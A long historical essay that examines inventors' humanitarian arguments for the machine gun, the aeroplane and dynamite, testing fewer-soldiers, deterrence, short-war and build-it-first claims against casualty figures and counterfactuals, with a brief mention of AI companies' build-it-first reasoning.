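# Inventors' humanitarian arguments for dangerous technologies, and what became of them

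## The arguments inventors have made and how to test them

A *humanitarian rationale* is a maker's claim that building a dangerous technology will leave people less harmed than not building it. Inventors, scientists and soldiers have offered such rationales for the machine gun, dynamite, poison gas, the bomber and the atomic bomb. Some companies now offer one for artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful developers had better be at or ahead of the frontier. These rationales promise quite different things, so different evidence would count against each.

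Defences of this kind are older than industrial weapons. The poet John Donne, newly made dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London, first preached there on Christmas Day 1621, at a time of what the Oxford Edition of the Sermons of John Donne calls "acute public anxiety over religious war on the continent". In *Sermon CXVII*, as Bible Study Tools prints it, Donne lists profitable things that human reason had found out, beginning with printing and then artillery. He believed that far fewer men died in war than "when the sword was the executioner" because of artillery, "by which wars come to quicker ends than heretofore", but the war then worrying his congregation lasted until 1648.

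The philosopher David Hume made a similar claim in his *History of England* (1754–1762). In his account of the battle of Crécy in 1346, where by some accounts the English brought a few early cannon, he remarked that artillery "seemed contrived for the destruction of mankind" but had "in the issue rendered battles less bloody". He argued that guns had made nations more equal, that conquest had become rarer and slower, and that the outcome of a war could now be so nearly calculated that a weaker state could see it was outmatched and either yield or find allies.

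Donne and Hume did not make guns, but people who did make weapons later took up the theme. Hudson Maxim, an American inventor of explosives, called the quick-firing gun "the greatest life-saving instrument ever invented" in *Defenseless America* (1915). In a letter of June 1917, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had expected their flying machine to "make further wars practically impossible".

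### Five arguments

Most claims of this sort come down to one of five arguments, though makers often ran several together.

- The *fewer-soldiers argument* is the claim that a more powerful weapon lets fewer people do the fighting, so that fewer face death. Richard Gatling gave this as his reason for inventing his rapid-firing gun, in a letter that American Heritage quotes.
- The *deterrence argument* is the claim that a weapon will prevent war because its use would be too terrible. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, took this view towards the end of his life, according to The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War*. The Wrights held a milder version, in which war would become unwinnable rather than unbearable.
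- The *short-war argument* is the claim that a shocking weapon ends a war sooner and so costs fewer lives in total. Donne's "quicker ends" is an early form of it, and advocates of bombing cities relied on it in the twentieth century.
- The *less-cruel argument* is the claim that a weapon kills or injures less, or more selectively, than the one it replaces. Its modern home is the precision weapon. The Diplomat regards the cleanest version of that promise as a fantasy, and points to the repeated air strikes on civilians in Afghanistan.
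- The *build-it-first argument* is the claim that a dangerous technology is coming anyway, so responsible people should have it before others do. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb used it, and AI companies use it now.

### Some bookkeeping

A little arithmetic helps to keep these apart. The formula below comes from no historian or inventor and is only a device for setting the arguments side by side:

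**war deaths = chance of war × people exposed × share of them dying per year × years**

The first factor is the probability of war, so the formula gives an expected number of deaths. Once a war has begun, that probability is 1. "People exposed" means everyone within reach of the war, including civilians. The share dying includes deaths from disease as well as bullets, which matters for Gatling's period because, by his own account, most of the dead he saw coming home had died of sickness and exposure. The formula leaves out injuries, so an argument that a weapon wounds less cruelly would have to be tested separately.

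Each of the first four arguments is that a weapon will improve one factor. Deterrence should lower the chance of war, fewer soldiers should mean fewer people exposed, a less cruel weapon should reduce the share of those people who die each year, and a shocking weapon should shorten the war. But a weapon can improve one factor and worsen another.

In a hypothetical war, an army of 100,000 soldiers loses 10% of its strength to death each year for two years. Recruits replace the dead, so 20,000 people die in total. If a new gun lets the government halve the army and nothing else changes, 10,000 die, and the inventor has saved 10,000 lives. But the gun might instead make attacking so difficult that neither side can finish the war, and the government might respond by raising an army of 300,000 and fighting for four years. At the same 10% a year, 120,000 people would die, even though a year of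 service would be no more dangerous for each soldier.

The deterrence argument has the same problem. If there is a 40% chance of a war that would kill 20,000 people, the expected toll is 8,000. If a new weapon cuts that chance to 10% but any war that does happen kills 120,000, the expected toll rises to 12,000. The weapon would prevent three out of four wars and still leave more people dead on average. To keep the expected toll from rising, it would have to cut the chance of war to about 6.7%.

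So a maker who promises an improvement on one factor is also assuming something about the others, usually without saying so. Hudson Maxim did spell out his reasoning. He argued that war is an industry and that "labor-saving machinery in war is life-saving machinery", and he compared it with the sewing machine, the typewriter and the dredges at work on the Panama Canal. But by his own account, all the men and women in the world could not have done a tenth of its writing in 1915 without the typewriter and the printing machine. People had used the machines to write vastly more, not just to do the same writing with less labor. If war works like his other industries, governments might well use the saved labor to wage more war.

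Maxim also reckoned that ten men with modern rifles could destroy a thousand of Hannibal's slingers before the slingers got within range. He may have been right, but the rifles save lives only on the side that has them, and only while the other side has none. His book argued for American rearmament, and an advantage to one side was enough for that purpose.

The aeroplane offers a real case in which a hoped-for gain on one factor turned up as a loss on another, at least as Orville Wright saw it. The brothers' reasoning ran through scouting. Aircraft would let each side watch the other, governments would realise that surprise attacks could no longer win, and no country would start a war against an equal if it had to win by "simply wearing out its enemy". That should have lowered the chance of war. In the same letter of 1917 Orville described the war that had come regardless. The two sides had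 about equal numbers of aircraft, each knew exactly what the other was doing, and neither could win on that account. Unless conditions changed, he thought, the fighting would go on for years. On this telling the machine did what the Wrights had expected of it, and the result was a longer war. (He probably gave the aeroplane too much credit. Trenches, railways and machine guns had a great deal to do with the deadlock.)

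Ten days after that letter, the New York Times Magazine published Findley (1917), *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Aeroplanes Would Win the War Within Ten Weeks*. The deterrence argument for the aeroplane had failed, and a short-war argument had replaced it. The United States never had 10,000 aeroplanes at the front, so the forecast was not tested.

### What would have happened otherwise

An inventor's rationale should be judged against the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the inventor had not built the weapon. Anyone who makes a fewer-soldiers, short-war or less-cruel argument expects the weapon to kill, but to kill fewer people than whatever armies would have used in its place. The usual objection, that the weapon killed a great many people, therefore refutes very little by itself. If a new gun kills 10,000 people in a war that would otherwise have killed 20,000, the inventor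 was right, however dreadful those deaths are. The objection is stronger against deterrence arguments, because a war fought with the weapon is one it failed to prevent. Even then, the weapon may have prevented other wars.

Apparent successes need the same treatment. A war that ends soon after a new weapon arrives may have been ending already. Donne compared the wars of his own day with those of the age of the sword, and Hume made a similar comparison, but much besides artillery had changed in between. Hume put the French dead at Crécy at more than 36,000, almost certainly far too many, and recorded that the English gave no quarter. Nearly any later battle looks restrained by comparison, and the difference may have had more to do with the taking of prisoners than with guns. Hume was also writing about battles, and less deadly battles don't necessarily make a war less deadly, since it may contain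 more of them or go on longer. Neither man counted deaths over whole wars.

The baseline needs to be chosen carefully. If Gatling had never worked on guns, somebody else would probably have built a workable rapid-firing gun before long. In that case, his contribution, good or bad, is the difference made by having the gun earlier. A maker cannot take credit for the lives a technology saved and then disown the deaths by arguing that someone else would have invented it.

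The baseline is even harder to establish for deterrence, because the evidence would consist of wars that did not happen. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox asked whether mutual nuclear deterrence occurs at all, and concluded that nobody can settle the question directly. They asked instead whether the conditions that deterrence requires are present. This is a weaker test, but its results can still count against the theory.

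### Was there a rival?

The build-it-first argument needs a different test. Someone who makes it can agree that the technology will make wars more likely, larger and longer, and still argue that it will exist anyway and that it matters who gets it first. Comparing a world with the weapon to a world without it doesn't test this argument, because the person making it claims the weapon will exist either way. The argument holds only if a rival was actually working on the weapon and able to finish it, and if getting it first changed the outcome.

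Governments have misjudged rivals' weapons programs before. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue that mistaken fears about what other countries were developing led the United States to rush into military technologies it did not necessarily need. They call this "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they also call both the Chinese Communist Party and Russia very real threats. But the build-it-first argument requires evidence that a rival is close to having the particular weapon, and hostility alone doesn't show that.

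If the rival is real, a lead might let the first holder deter the other side, or bargain for limits before it loses its advantage. The lead might also achieve nothing, if the rival catches up in a few years. Or it might make matters worse, by proving that the technology is possible and frightening the rival into a serious effort. A test of the claim that "it was coming anyway" therefore has to allow for the possibility that the rival's effort was partly the leader's own doing.

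### Whether the makers meant it

Inventors made many of their best-known statements years after the invention or while trying to sell it. Gatling wrote his letter about smaller armies twelve years after the American Civil War. When he was selling the gun in 1863, he had instead argued, in a manifesto quoted by HistoryNet, that no troops could withstand such a weapon because men will not fight "when there is no chance of victory". He was promising quick surrender, which would have appealed to buyers. The Diplomat lists Hiram Maxim, Hudson's brother and the inventor of the Maxim machine gun, among those who hoped to make war unthinkable. Invention & Technology (2010) traces his gun to an American friend's advice on how to make "a pile of money", though he may have had both motives.

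The Wrights left a fuller record. Their sales letter of January 1905, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002), offered the government a machine for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war", at a contract price or under licence, and did not mention peace. Orville's public statements on that subject came during the First World War. In Kelly (1915), *Flying Machines and the War*, he predicted that the aeroplane would prevent war by making its cost prohibitive, and in April 1917, as HistoryNet reports, he told Harper's Magazine that it would tend "to make war impossible". A sceptic could easily conclude that he thought of this argument afterwards.

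One letter from 1905 is evidence against that. After the War Department turned the brothers down, their friend and fellow experimenter Octave Chanute advised them to consider an approach from the British. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, argued that the machine was worth more to Britain, that the British could draw more freely on secret service funds and so would probably pay better and sooner, and that the invention would "make more for peace" in British hands, because news of it would get about and "deter embroilments". The peace argument favored the same buyer as the financial ones, which is a reason for some suspicion. Still, the idea was evidently circulating among the Wrights' friends while the sale was pending. Orville also later based his case for peace on scouting, the use the brothers were offering in January. They may have held this belief from the start and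 left it out of a business letter, but the evidence fits nearly as well with their having come to it gradually.

Whether a maker believed an argument and whether it was true are largely separate questions. A gun might shorten a war even if its maker never believed it would. The build-it-first argument is a partial exception because it depends on the people in the lead being responsible. If they are less careful than they say, their insincerity is itself a reason to think the argument false. For other arguments, motive mostly affects how far to trust a maker's forecasts, and even there the surviving evidence leans towards famous inventors, who may not be a fair sample.

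The electrical inventor Nikola Tesla is a rare example of an inventor who rejected his own earlier belief. In Tesla and Viereck's *A Machine to End War*, published in *Liberty* magazine in February 1935, he said that "like other inventors" he had once thought more destructive weapons could stop war, but that he had underestimated "man's combative instinct". He then proposed a machine that would project a stream of particles able to destroy anything within 200 miles. He argued that its main use would be defensive, so every country that built one would be safe from attack and war would lose its purpose. He conceded that there might be several destructive wars before the world accepted it. Nobody ever built the machine, so his second argument has not been tested.

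## The machine gun: fewer soldiers, fewer deaths

Richard Gatling, an inventor of farm machinery, was living in Indianapolis when the American Civil War began in 1861. He watched troops leave for the front and went to the railroad depot to look at the bodies that came back. In an 1877 letter to a friend, which American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes at length, he wrote that seeing these men, most of them dead of sickness, gave him the idea for the gun. He reasoned that a gun that could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for big armies, so far fewer men would face battle or disease.

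Gatling was right that disease killed more soldiers than battle did. The usual estimates for the Union side are about 110,000 deaths from battle and 220,000 from disease. This makes his argument stronger than it sounds, because a soldier who stays at home can't catch typhoid in camp, however deadly the gun that replaced him. If the Union had halved its army and the death rate from disease had stayed the same, about 110,000 fewer men would have died of disease, and deaths in battle would have had to double to cancel the gain.

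Gatling's argument has the same weakness as Hudson Maxim's comparison with the typewriter. Gatling assumed the amount of "battle duty" would stay fixed, but a government that expects its enemy to buy the same gun has no reason to stop at the old amount.

He also overstated what the gun could do. According to HistoryNet, the wartime model fired 150 rounds a minute and needed a crew of four to six. A practised soldier with a muzzle-loading rifle managed about three rounds a minute, so the gun fired as fast as 50 riflemen, and each crew member replaced about ten. Somebody also had to collect the spent steel chambers and reload them by hand. Replacing ten riflemen with one gunner would still have greatly reduced the number of soldiers needed for shooting, but soldiers spend much of a war garrisoning towns and guarding supply lines, which a gun can't do for them.

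The Civil War never really tested the idea. The Union's chief of ordnance, James Ripley, thought repeating weapons wasted ammunition, and HistoryNet finds no verifiable proof that anyone fired a Gatling in combat during the war. A few dozen more would probably have made little difference, because the early gun was prone to jamming, could not swivel from side to side, and left its crew within range of enemy rifles.

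### Gatling's motives, and Maxim's

In *The Gun*, a history of automatic weapons (opening reprinted in VPM's *Excerpt*, 2010), C. J. Chivers writes that Gatling's records "make clear that he was driven by profits", but also that he never stopped claiming that compassion had first motivated him. Both could be true. In Gatling's favor, he had made part of the argument before the 1877 letter. When he applied for his patent in 1862, he told the Patent Office that he wanted a gun that "can be operated by few men". But that would have appealed to any buyer, and in the passage Chivers quotes, Gatling did not say that armies would therefore need fewer soldiers.

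In a letter to President Lincoln of 18 February 1864, Gatling called the gun the most effective implement of the war and "just the thing needed to aid in crushing the present rebellion". In the passages that HistoryNet quotes, he offered Lincoln victory and did not mention smaller armies. This is weak evidence against his humanitarian claim, since a man who hoped to save lives by ending the war might well write to a commander-in-chief in those terms. American Heritage's report that he also offered the gun to the Confederacy, and belonged to a secret society that sympathised with it, would be more damaging if true. But HistoryNet suggests that his competitors spread the story about the society, and a second HistoryNet article says he opposed slavery and sold only to the Union. The accusation that he tried to arm both sides looks unproven.

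The company's sales methods are harder to reconcile with the letter to his friend. The American Social History Project's *The President of the B&O Railroad Announces Wage Cuts* recounts how John W. Garrett, president of the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad, cut wages in July 1877 and set off a strike that spread across the country and left scores of people dead. On 24 August Edgar Welles, treasurer of the Gatling Gun Company, wrote to Garrett suggesting that he buy Gatlings before the next strike. The blog post *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reprints the letter, in which Welles pointed out that four or five men could work the gun, so that "a few tried employees" would give the railroad "a perfect means of defence within itself".

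Welles made the fewer-soldiers argument without its humanitarian half. The gun would spare the railroad a large force of guards, and it would be used against strikers. The post's author found no evidence of how Garrett responded. Gatling did not sign the letter, so it is better evidence about the company than about him. It was consistent with the company's other sales methods. According to George Chinn, who wrote a history of the machine gun for the US Navy and is cited in American Heritage, the company's demonstrators had been known to set up their guns against a prospective customer's enemy and repel a real charge.

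Late in life Gatling had doubts. According to We're History's *Richard Jordan Gatling and His Gun*, his biographer Julia Keller found that he stopped just short of wishing he had never invented it. HistoryNet goes further and has him sometimes expressing regret, because the gun had not deterred war as he had hoped. (He had evidently come to hold the deterrence argument as well.)

Hiram Maxim, by contrast, built a better gun and rarely made a humanitarian argument for it. According to American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim*, a friend told him that if he wanted to make a pile of money, he should invent something that would let Europeans "cut each other's throats with greater facility". In 1884 Maxim produced a gun that used its own recoil to eject the spent cartridge and load the next, so it kept firing for as long as the gunner held the trigger. It could fire 2,000 rounds in three minutes. Basil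 Zaharoff, a salesman for Maxim's chief competitor, bribed officials and sabotaged Maxim's demonstrations until the two companies merged and Zaharoff joined the combined firm. Britain knighted Maxim in 1901.

Armies bought both men's guns for the same reasons and used them in the same ways. Whatever Gatling felt at the railroad depot did not affect what his customers did, and he had no way to make it do so, because the buyers decided how many soldiers to keep.

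### More guns and more men

Gatling did not try to restrict his invention to one country. *The Gun of the Age*, an 1872 magazine article by Rogers, quotes the boast that he sent full descriptions and diagrams "to all parts of the civilized world". Russia placed a large order in 1867. According to EBSCO, the Ottoman Empire responded to Russian armament by buying 230 Gatlings from an Austrian licensee. The two empires went to war in 1877. By the First World War all the combatants were using Maxim's recoil principle, and Germany had been making guns under his patents since the 1890s.

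Once both sides have the gun, neither can easily reduce its army. Suppose two armies of 100,000 adopt a weapon that multiplies each soldier's fire by ten. Either could cut itself to 10,000 men and shoot as much as before, but it would then face an enemy with ten times its firepower. The two could safely shrink together only by agreement, which Gatling's letter does not mention.

Armies grew instead of shrinking. In 1870 the German states mobilised about 1.2 million men against France. Germany mobilised nearly 4 million in August 1914, and at least 11 million Germans served before the war ended. The belligerents together mobilised about 65 million men between 1914 and 1918. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and shows the same pattern over a longer period. In years when they were at war,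 these powers had an average of about 482,000 men under arms in the nineteenth century and 2.76 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population in the forces doubled, from 1.7% to 3.4%.

Onorato and colleagues attribute this mainly to railways, not the machine gun. They quote a writer who in 1918 called the new style of warfare a product "not of trenches, or machine guns, or artillery, but of railroads". Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, and one that numbered in the millions would have starved. In their data the jump comes after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways. Countries with more track also mobilised more men, even after allowing for population and income. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but cite evidence that governments did not generally lay extra track because they expected a war.

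This clears Gatling of having created the mass army, but it also shows where his reasoning went wrong. He assumed that a state kept as many soldiers as it needed to produce a certain amount of fire. But at least before the railway, the number of men a state could move and feed limited the size of its army. When that limit rose, governments raised more men and also gave them better guns. Onorato and colleagues add that the spread of breech-loading rifles made large armies more desirable. If so, better weapons made each extra soldier more valuable, the opposite of what Gatling expected.

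Something like his prediction came true a century later. After about 1970, the share of the population that great powers mobilised in wartime fell to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues link this decline to cruise missiles and other weapons that strike accurately from far away, which let states fight without massing men near the target. There have been few great-power wars since then to measure, and nuclear weapons are probably a large part of the reason. The decline is still the best evidence that technology can shrink armies, though states adopted the weapons that may have caused it for reasons that had little to do with protecting soldiers from disease.

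### Guns on one side only

The fewer-soldiers argument worked best where the enemy had no machine guns, and its promoters knew this. Ebenezer Rogers, the retired British officer who wrote the 1872 article, was secretly a paid lecturer for the company. One advantage he listed was that "three or four men at most" need risk their lives. He also recommended the gun for the colonies, where it could "supply the deficiency of numbers" as Britain withdrew troops. This was almost exactly Gatling's idea, except that the gun would save soldiers on only one side.

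According to American Heritage, 370 men with a few Gatlings held Alexandria for four days in 1882 by overawing thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops. If the story is accurate, it is about as close as anyone came to what Gatling described, because a small force did the work of a large one largely through fear. (A similar story, that Gatlings scared a mob away from a New York newspaper during the 1863 draft riots, is less certain, since accounts disagree about which newspaper.) But in 1879, during the war against the Zulu kingdom, a single British Gatling killed 473 people in a few minutes.

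At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 with Maxim guns met some 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state, most of whom attacked on foot across open ground. More than 10,000 of the Sudanese died, against about 48 on the other side. Artillery and massed rifles did much of this killing, but the battle still showed the British public that an army could fight a war while losing very few soldiers. If the dead on both sides are counted, it was a massacre. Gatling's argument was about men exposed to death, and it gives no reason to exclude the Sudanese.

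Easy victories might also have made governments more willing to fight, which would raise the chance of war in the bookkeeping formula. This is plausible but hard to prove. Rogers listed recent British campaigns in New Zealand, Abyssinia, West Africa and British Honduras and wished the troops there had had Gatlings, so Britain had evidently been willing to fight colonial wars without them.

### The trenches

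In the First World War both sides had machine guns, and early attackers who walked towards them died in great numbers. The armies then dug in, and the western front barely moved for years. A gun that a few men can fire from a protected position helps a defender far more than an attacker, who has to carry it forward, and the early models were heavy. On the formula, the gun's main fault was probably that it helped to lengthen the war.

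Defenders had gained much of their advantage before machine guns were common. In *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986), a team led by the military historian Trevor Dupuy analysed 595 battles fought since 1600. Attackers won 77% of those in the seventeenth century but only 49% of those between 1860 and 1899. The team attributes the sudden drop around 1860 to the rifled musket and its elongated bullet, which increased the infantryman's effective range from under 200 metres to over 1,000.

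Machine guns did not do most of the killing either. Dupuy and colleagues attribute more than half of the casualties in both world wars to artillery, which had become far more effective once an observer with a field telephone could direct guns hidden behind a hill. American Heritage repeats a claim by Chinn that machine guns caused 92% of First World War casualties. That can't be right, because it would leave only 8% for shells, rifles, grenades, gas and everything else. Machine guns did cause some casualties indirectly, in ways a count of wounds would miss. They kept men in the trenches, where shells hit them, and armies fired a great many of those shells to destroy machine-gun positions.

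### Disease and the daily casualty rate

Two long trends seem to favor Gatling's argument. First, deaths from disease, which he most wanted to prevent, became much rarer. Dupuy and colleagues estimate that disease was the largest single cause of losses in armies until about 1906. Roughly one in ten of the men who served the Union died of disease. Of the 4.7 million Americans who served in the First World War, about one in 75 died of causes other than battle, despite the influenza pandemic. Their war was shorter, but that explains less than half of the difference.

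Gatling had expected to reduce deaths from disease by putting fewer men in camp. Instead, the number of men more than doubled, and each was much less likely to die, chiefly because of vaccination, cleaner water, better sanitation and better medical care. One American family worked on both machine guns and disease prevention. According to American Heritage, the father of William Gorgas, the army doctor whose campaign against yellow fever made it possible to dig the Panama Canal, invented an early machine gun for the Confederacy.

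The second trend is more surprising. Dupuy gave each weapon a *theoretical lethality index*, the number of casualties it could cause in an hour if it fired at a crowd standing one to a square metre. The index combines rate of fire, reliability, accuracy, range, mobility and how badly each hit wounds. A mid-nineteenth-century rifle scores 102, a First World War machine gun 3,463, and the French 75-millimetre field gun 386,530. (The gap between the last two is another reason to doubt that machine guns caused nearly all the casualties.)

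Soldiers do not stand one to a square metre, and they spread out as weapons improved. Dupuy's measure of *dispersion* is the ground that an army of 100,000 occupies, divided by the number of men:

| Period | Square metres per man | Lethality index per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 10 | 2.00 |
| American Civil War | 257.5 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 2,475 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 27,500 | 0.47 |
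| Arab-Israeli war of 1973 | 35,000 | 0.47 |

The right-hand column is the total index for all of an army's weapons, divided by the area the army covers. By that measure a modern battlefield is less dangerous than an ancient one, and the share of a force that becomes casualties in a day of battle has fallen accordingly. Around 1630 it was about 15% for the winner and 30% for the loser, and by the Mexican War of the 1840s it was 8% and 15%. Lawrence notes in *Dispersion versus Lethality* that troops also fought from further away and used more cover, and concludes that these changes together have outweighed the increase in firepower.

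The decline in casualty rates was interrupted between 1861 and 1871, when the new rifle bullet doubled them, so Gatling watched the trains during one of the worst decades in the series. Dupuy and colleagues think no later weapon, including the machine gun, affected casualty rates as dramatically. The table shows another setback between the Civil War and the First World War, when weapons became deadlier faster than armies spread out their soldiers.

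A deadlier gun does not automatically make a day of battle deadlier, so the rate of fire alone does not refute Gatling. He could even claim to have been right that fewer men would be needed to hold the same ground. A Civil War army of 100,000 held a front of about 8.6 kilometres, while a First World War army of that size held about 14.3, or some 40% fewer men per kilometre. But the armies of 1914 used the men they had saved to extend their lines, until the front ran from the Belgian coast to Switzerland and each side needed millions of soldiers to hold it.

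The casualty rates also leave out most of what determines a war's total losses. They measure the share of a force killed or wounded per day of fighting. They are lower for large units than for small ones, because a smaller part of a large unit is in contact with the enemy, so some of the decline may reflect the growth of armies. They also don't account for how many days the fighting lasted. An army of 100,000 that loses 15% of its men in a one-day battle has 15,000 casualties. An army of a million that loses 1% a day for a month, and replaces them as it goes, has 300,000. Battles in Napoleon's time usually ended within a day or two, while the battle of the Somme in 1916 lasted more than four months.

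## Dynamite and the weapon too terrible to use

Late in life Gatling hoped that his gun would frighten nations out of fighting, but people more often link that hope with Alfred Nobel. Nobel did think that a destructive enough weapon might end war, but he spoke of it as something still to come. He invented dynamite in 1867 as a blasting explosive, and the humanitarian case for it was that miners could handle it without setting it off by accident. Most of the popular story about him is wrong or unproven. In that story, he invented dynamite believing it would end war, read an obituary that called him a merchant of death, and founded his peace prize out of remorse.

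### Making nitroglycerine safe to carry

The Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero discovered nitroglycerine, the active ingredient of dynamite, in the 1840s by stirring drops of glycerine into a cooled mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids. When he heated a drop in a test tube, it exploded and scarred his face permanently. Sachs (2024) recounts in *Between Research and Responsibility* that Sobrero kept the discovery secret for more than a year and published in 1847 because research on similar explosives had made it impossible to hide. He later wrote that the deaths nitroglycerine had caused left him "almost ashamed to admit to be its discoverer".

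Each molecule of nitroglycerine contains both fuel and the oxygen to burn it, so the liquid can turn into hot gas almost at once:

**4 C₃H₅N₃O₉ → 12 CO₂ + 10 H₂O + 6 N₂ + O₂**

Black powder, which miners had used until then, is a mixture of charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, and a flame has to spread from grain to grain. In nitroglycerine, a shock wave travelling at up to several kilometres a second sets off the reaction as it passes. That makes it much better at shattering rock, but an accidental knock can also set it off by compressing tiny air bubbles in the liquid until they are hot enough to start the reaction. The liquid also seeps out of its containers, and any acid left over from manufacture slowly breaks it down, which builds up heat and gas inside a sealed can.

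In 1864 an explosion at Nobel's works in Stockholm killed his younger brother Emil. The authorities barred Nobel from experimenting inside the city, so he moved his work to a barge on a lake. As he and others shipped nitroglycerine abroad, Sachs lists accidents in New York, Panama, San Francisco, Australia, Germany and Belgium. In San Francisco in April 1866, workmen tried to open a leaking crate in a freight yard, and the explosion killed 15 people. In 1869 Britain banned making, importing or carrying nitroglycerine without a licence.

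Nobel had already worked out how to set the oil off on purpose. A flame alone does not do it reliably, so he put a small tube of gunpowder, with a fuse, inside a larger container of nitroglycerine, and the gunpowder's explosion supplied the shock. He soon replaced the gunpowder with a metal cap containing mercury fulminate. To make the main charge harder to set off by accident, he then soaked the oil into kieselguhr, an earth made of the porous shells of fossil algae, which can hold about three times its own weight in oil. Workers could mould the resulting paste into sticks. The paste did not splash, the earth cushioned it against knocks, and it still exploded fully when a cap went off inside it. The caps could be carried in a separate box.

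Nobel sold the product as dynamite, or Nobel's Safety Powder. It was safer than liquid nitroglycerine but still dangerous. The nitroglycerine could sweat out of damp sticks, and it froze at about 13°C, so miners in cold countries sometimes died thawing dynamite on a stove.

In *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001), Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig, credits dynamite with making possible the Suez and Panama canals and the Gotthard railway tunnel through the Swiss Alps. The claim about Suez is doubtful, because workers had been digging the canal since 1859, largely through sand, and it opened only two years after Nobel patented dynamite. The Gotthard is a better example. Its builders started in 1872 and broke through 15 kilometres of rock in about seven and a half years, while the builders of the somewhat shorter Mont Cenis tunnel, who used black powder, needed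 thirteen. Better drills explain part of the difference.

Whether dynamite saved lives depends on what we compare it with. Compared with shipping liquid nitroglycerine, it almost certainly did. But if nobody had found a way to make nitroglycerine portable, governments would probably have kept it off the roads, and most miners would have gone on using black powder. A few large projects might have made nitroglycerine on the spot, as the Central Pacific Railroad did in the Sierra Nevada in 1867. Compared with that world, the answer is less clear, because dynamite encouraged people to blast far more rock. About 200 men died building the Gotthard tunnel, from flooding and runaway wagons as well as explosions. At Bas Obispo in 1908, about 20 tonnes of dynamite exploded prematurely in the Panama Canal works and killed 23. The railways, ore and canal that came from this blasting are a respectable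 defence of dynamite, but they don't show that it saved lives.

### Bombs in handbags

Because dynamite was safe to carry, it suited bombers as well as miners. From 1881 to 1885 the Fenians, Irish republicans with much of their organisation and money in the United States, bombed targets in Britain to force it out of Ireland. In February 1884 they left bags of American commercial dynamite, with clockwork to fire the detonators, at four London railway stations. The bag at Victoria exploded and wrecked the cloakroom, but the other three failed to go off. On 24 January 1885 they set off bombs at the Tower of London, in Westminster Hall and in the chamber of the House of Commons.

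Britain responded with the Explosive Substances Act 1883, which Parliament passed in a single day. It allowed a life sentence for causing an explosion likely to endanger life, even if nobody was hurt. It also required anyone caught with explosives in suspicious circumstances to show a lawful purpose. Germany passed an explosives law in 1884, after anarchists tried to blow up the Kaiser with dynamite at the opening of a monument.

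However, a secret nitroglycerine factory in Birmingham prompted the British Act. The bombers had been taking the raw liquid to London by train in rubber bags. Newspapers tended to call any bomb dynamite, but several of the century's most famous attacks used other explosives.

| Attack | Main charge | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Felice Orsini's attempt on Napoleon III, Paris, 1858 | Mercury fulminate | 8 or more |
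| Clerkenwell prison, London, 1867 | Gunpowder | 12 or more |
| Winter Palace, St Petersburg, 1880 | Dynamite | 11 |
| Killing of Tsar Alexander II, 1881 | Nitroglycerine jelly | 4 or more |
| Mansion House, London, March 1881 | Gunpowder | None |
| London Underground, October 1883 | Probably dynamite | None |
| Haymarket, Chicago, 1886 | Probably dynamite | 11 or more, some of them shot |
| Ravachol's bombs, Paris, March 1892 | Dynamite stolen from a quarry | None |
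| Los Angeles Times building, 1910 | Dynamite | 21 |

Dynamite clearly made bombing easier. The Fenians who attacked Clerkenwell prison had to bring their heavy barrel of gunpowder on a barrow, while the bombers of 1884 could check their dynamite in as luggage. But dynamite did not make bombing reliably deadlier, since the barrel at Clerkenwell killed more people than the whole campaign of 1881 to 1885. Without dynamite, the bombers would still have had gunpowder, fulminate and homemade nitroglycerine. This reduces Nobel's share of the blame for the bombings and, by the same reasoning, his share of the credit for the tunnels. Sachs calls the discovery of dynamite inevitable, given how many chemists had contributed to it.

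The anarchist Albert Parsons was among those who did make a deterrence argument for dynamite. At his sentencing in 1886, after a Chicago jury had convicted him over the Haymarket bombing, he told the court that dynamite would end war by making it unsafe for the people who waged it.

### What Nobel told Bertha von Suttner

Nobel's own deterrence argument is known mainly from one remark to Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist and peace campaigner: "Perhaps my factories will put an end to war even sooner than your Congresses." He added that once two army corps could destroy each other "in a second", all civilised nations would probably recoil and disband their troops.

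According to von Suttner (1910), in *Memoirs of Bertha von Suttner*, Nobel made the remark about his factories to her in person in Zurich. She and her husband had come from a peace congress in Bern, where she was still writing letters on 31 August 1892, so the conversation probably took place in the first days of September. She was admiring the villas around the city, and Nobel observed that silkworms had spun all that. She replied that dynamite factories might be even more profitable than silk mills, "and less innocent", and he answered with the remark about his factories. Writers often get the occasion wrong. National Geographic (2017) has Nobel writing the words to her. The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* also puts them in a letter, with an extra clause about total devastation, and Andrews (2016), in *Did a Premature Obituary Inspire the Nobel Prize?*, dates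 the letter to 1890.

Nobel did write to her in April 1890, which may be where the wrong date comes from. In that letter he praised her anti-war novel *Lay Down Your Arms* and teased her for crying "down with arms" while using her style and ideas as weapons, but he did not mention deterrence. Nobody else recorded the Zurich conversation. The historian Irwin Abrams notes in the United Nations Library at Geneva's *Bertha von Suttner and Other Women in Pursuit of Peace* that scholars have generally believed her account and that she probably worked from diary notes.

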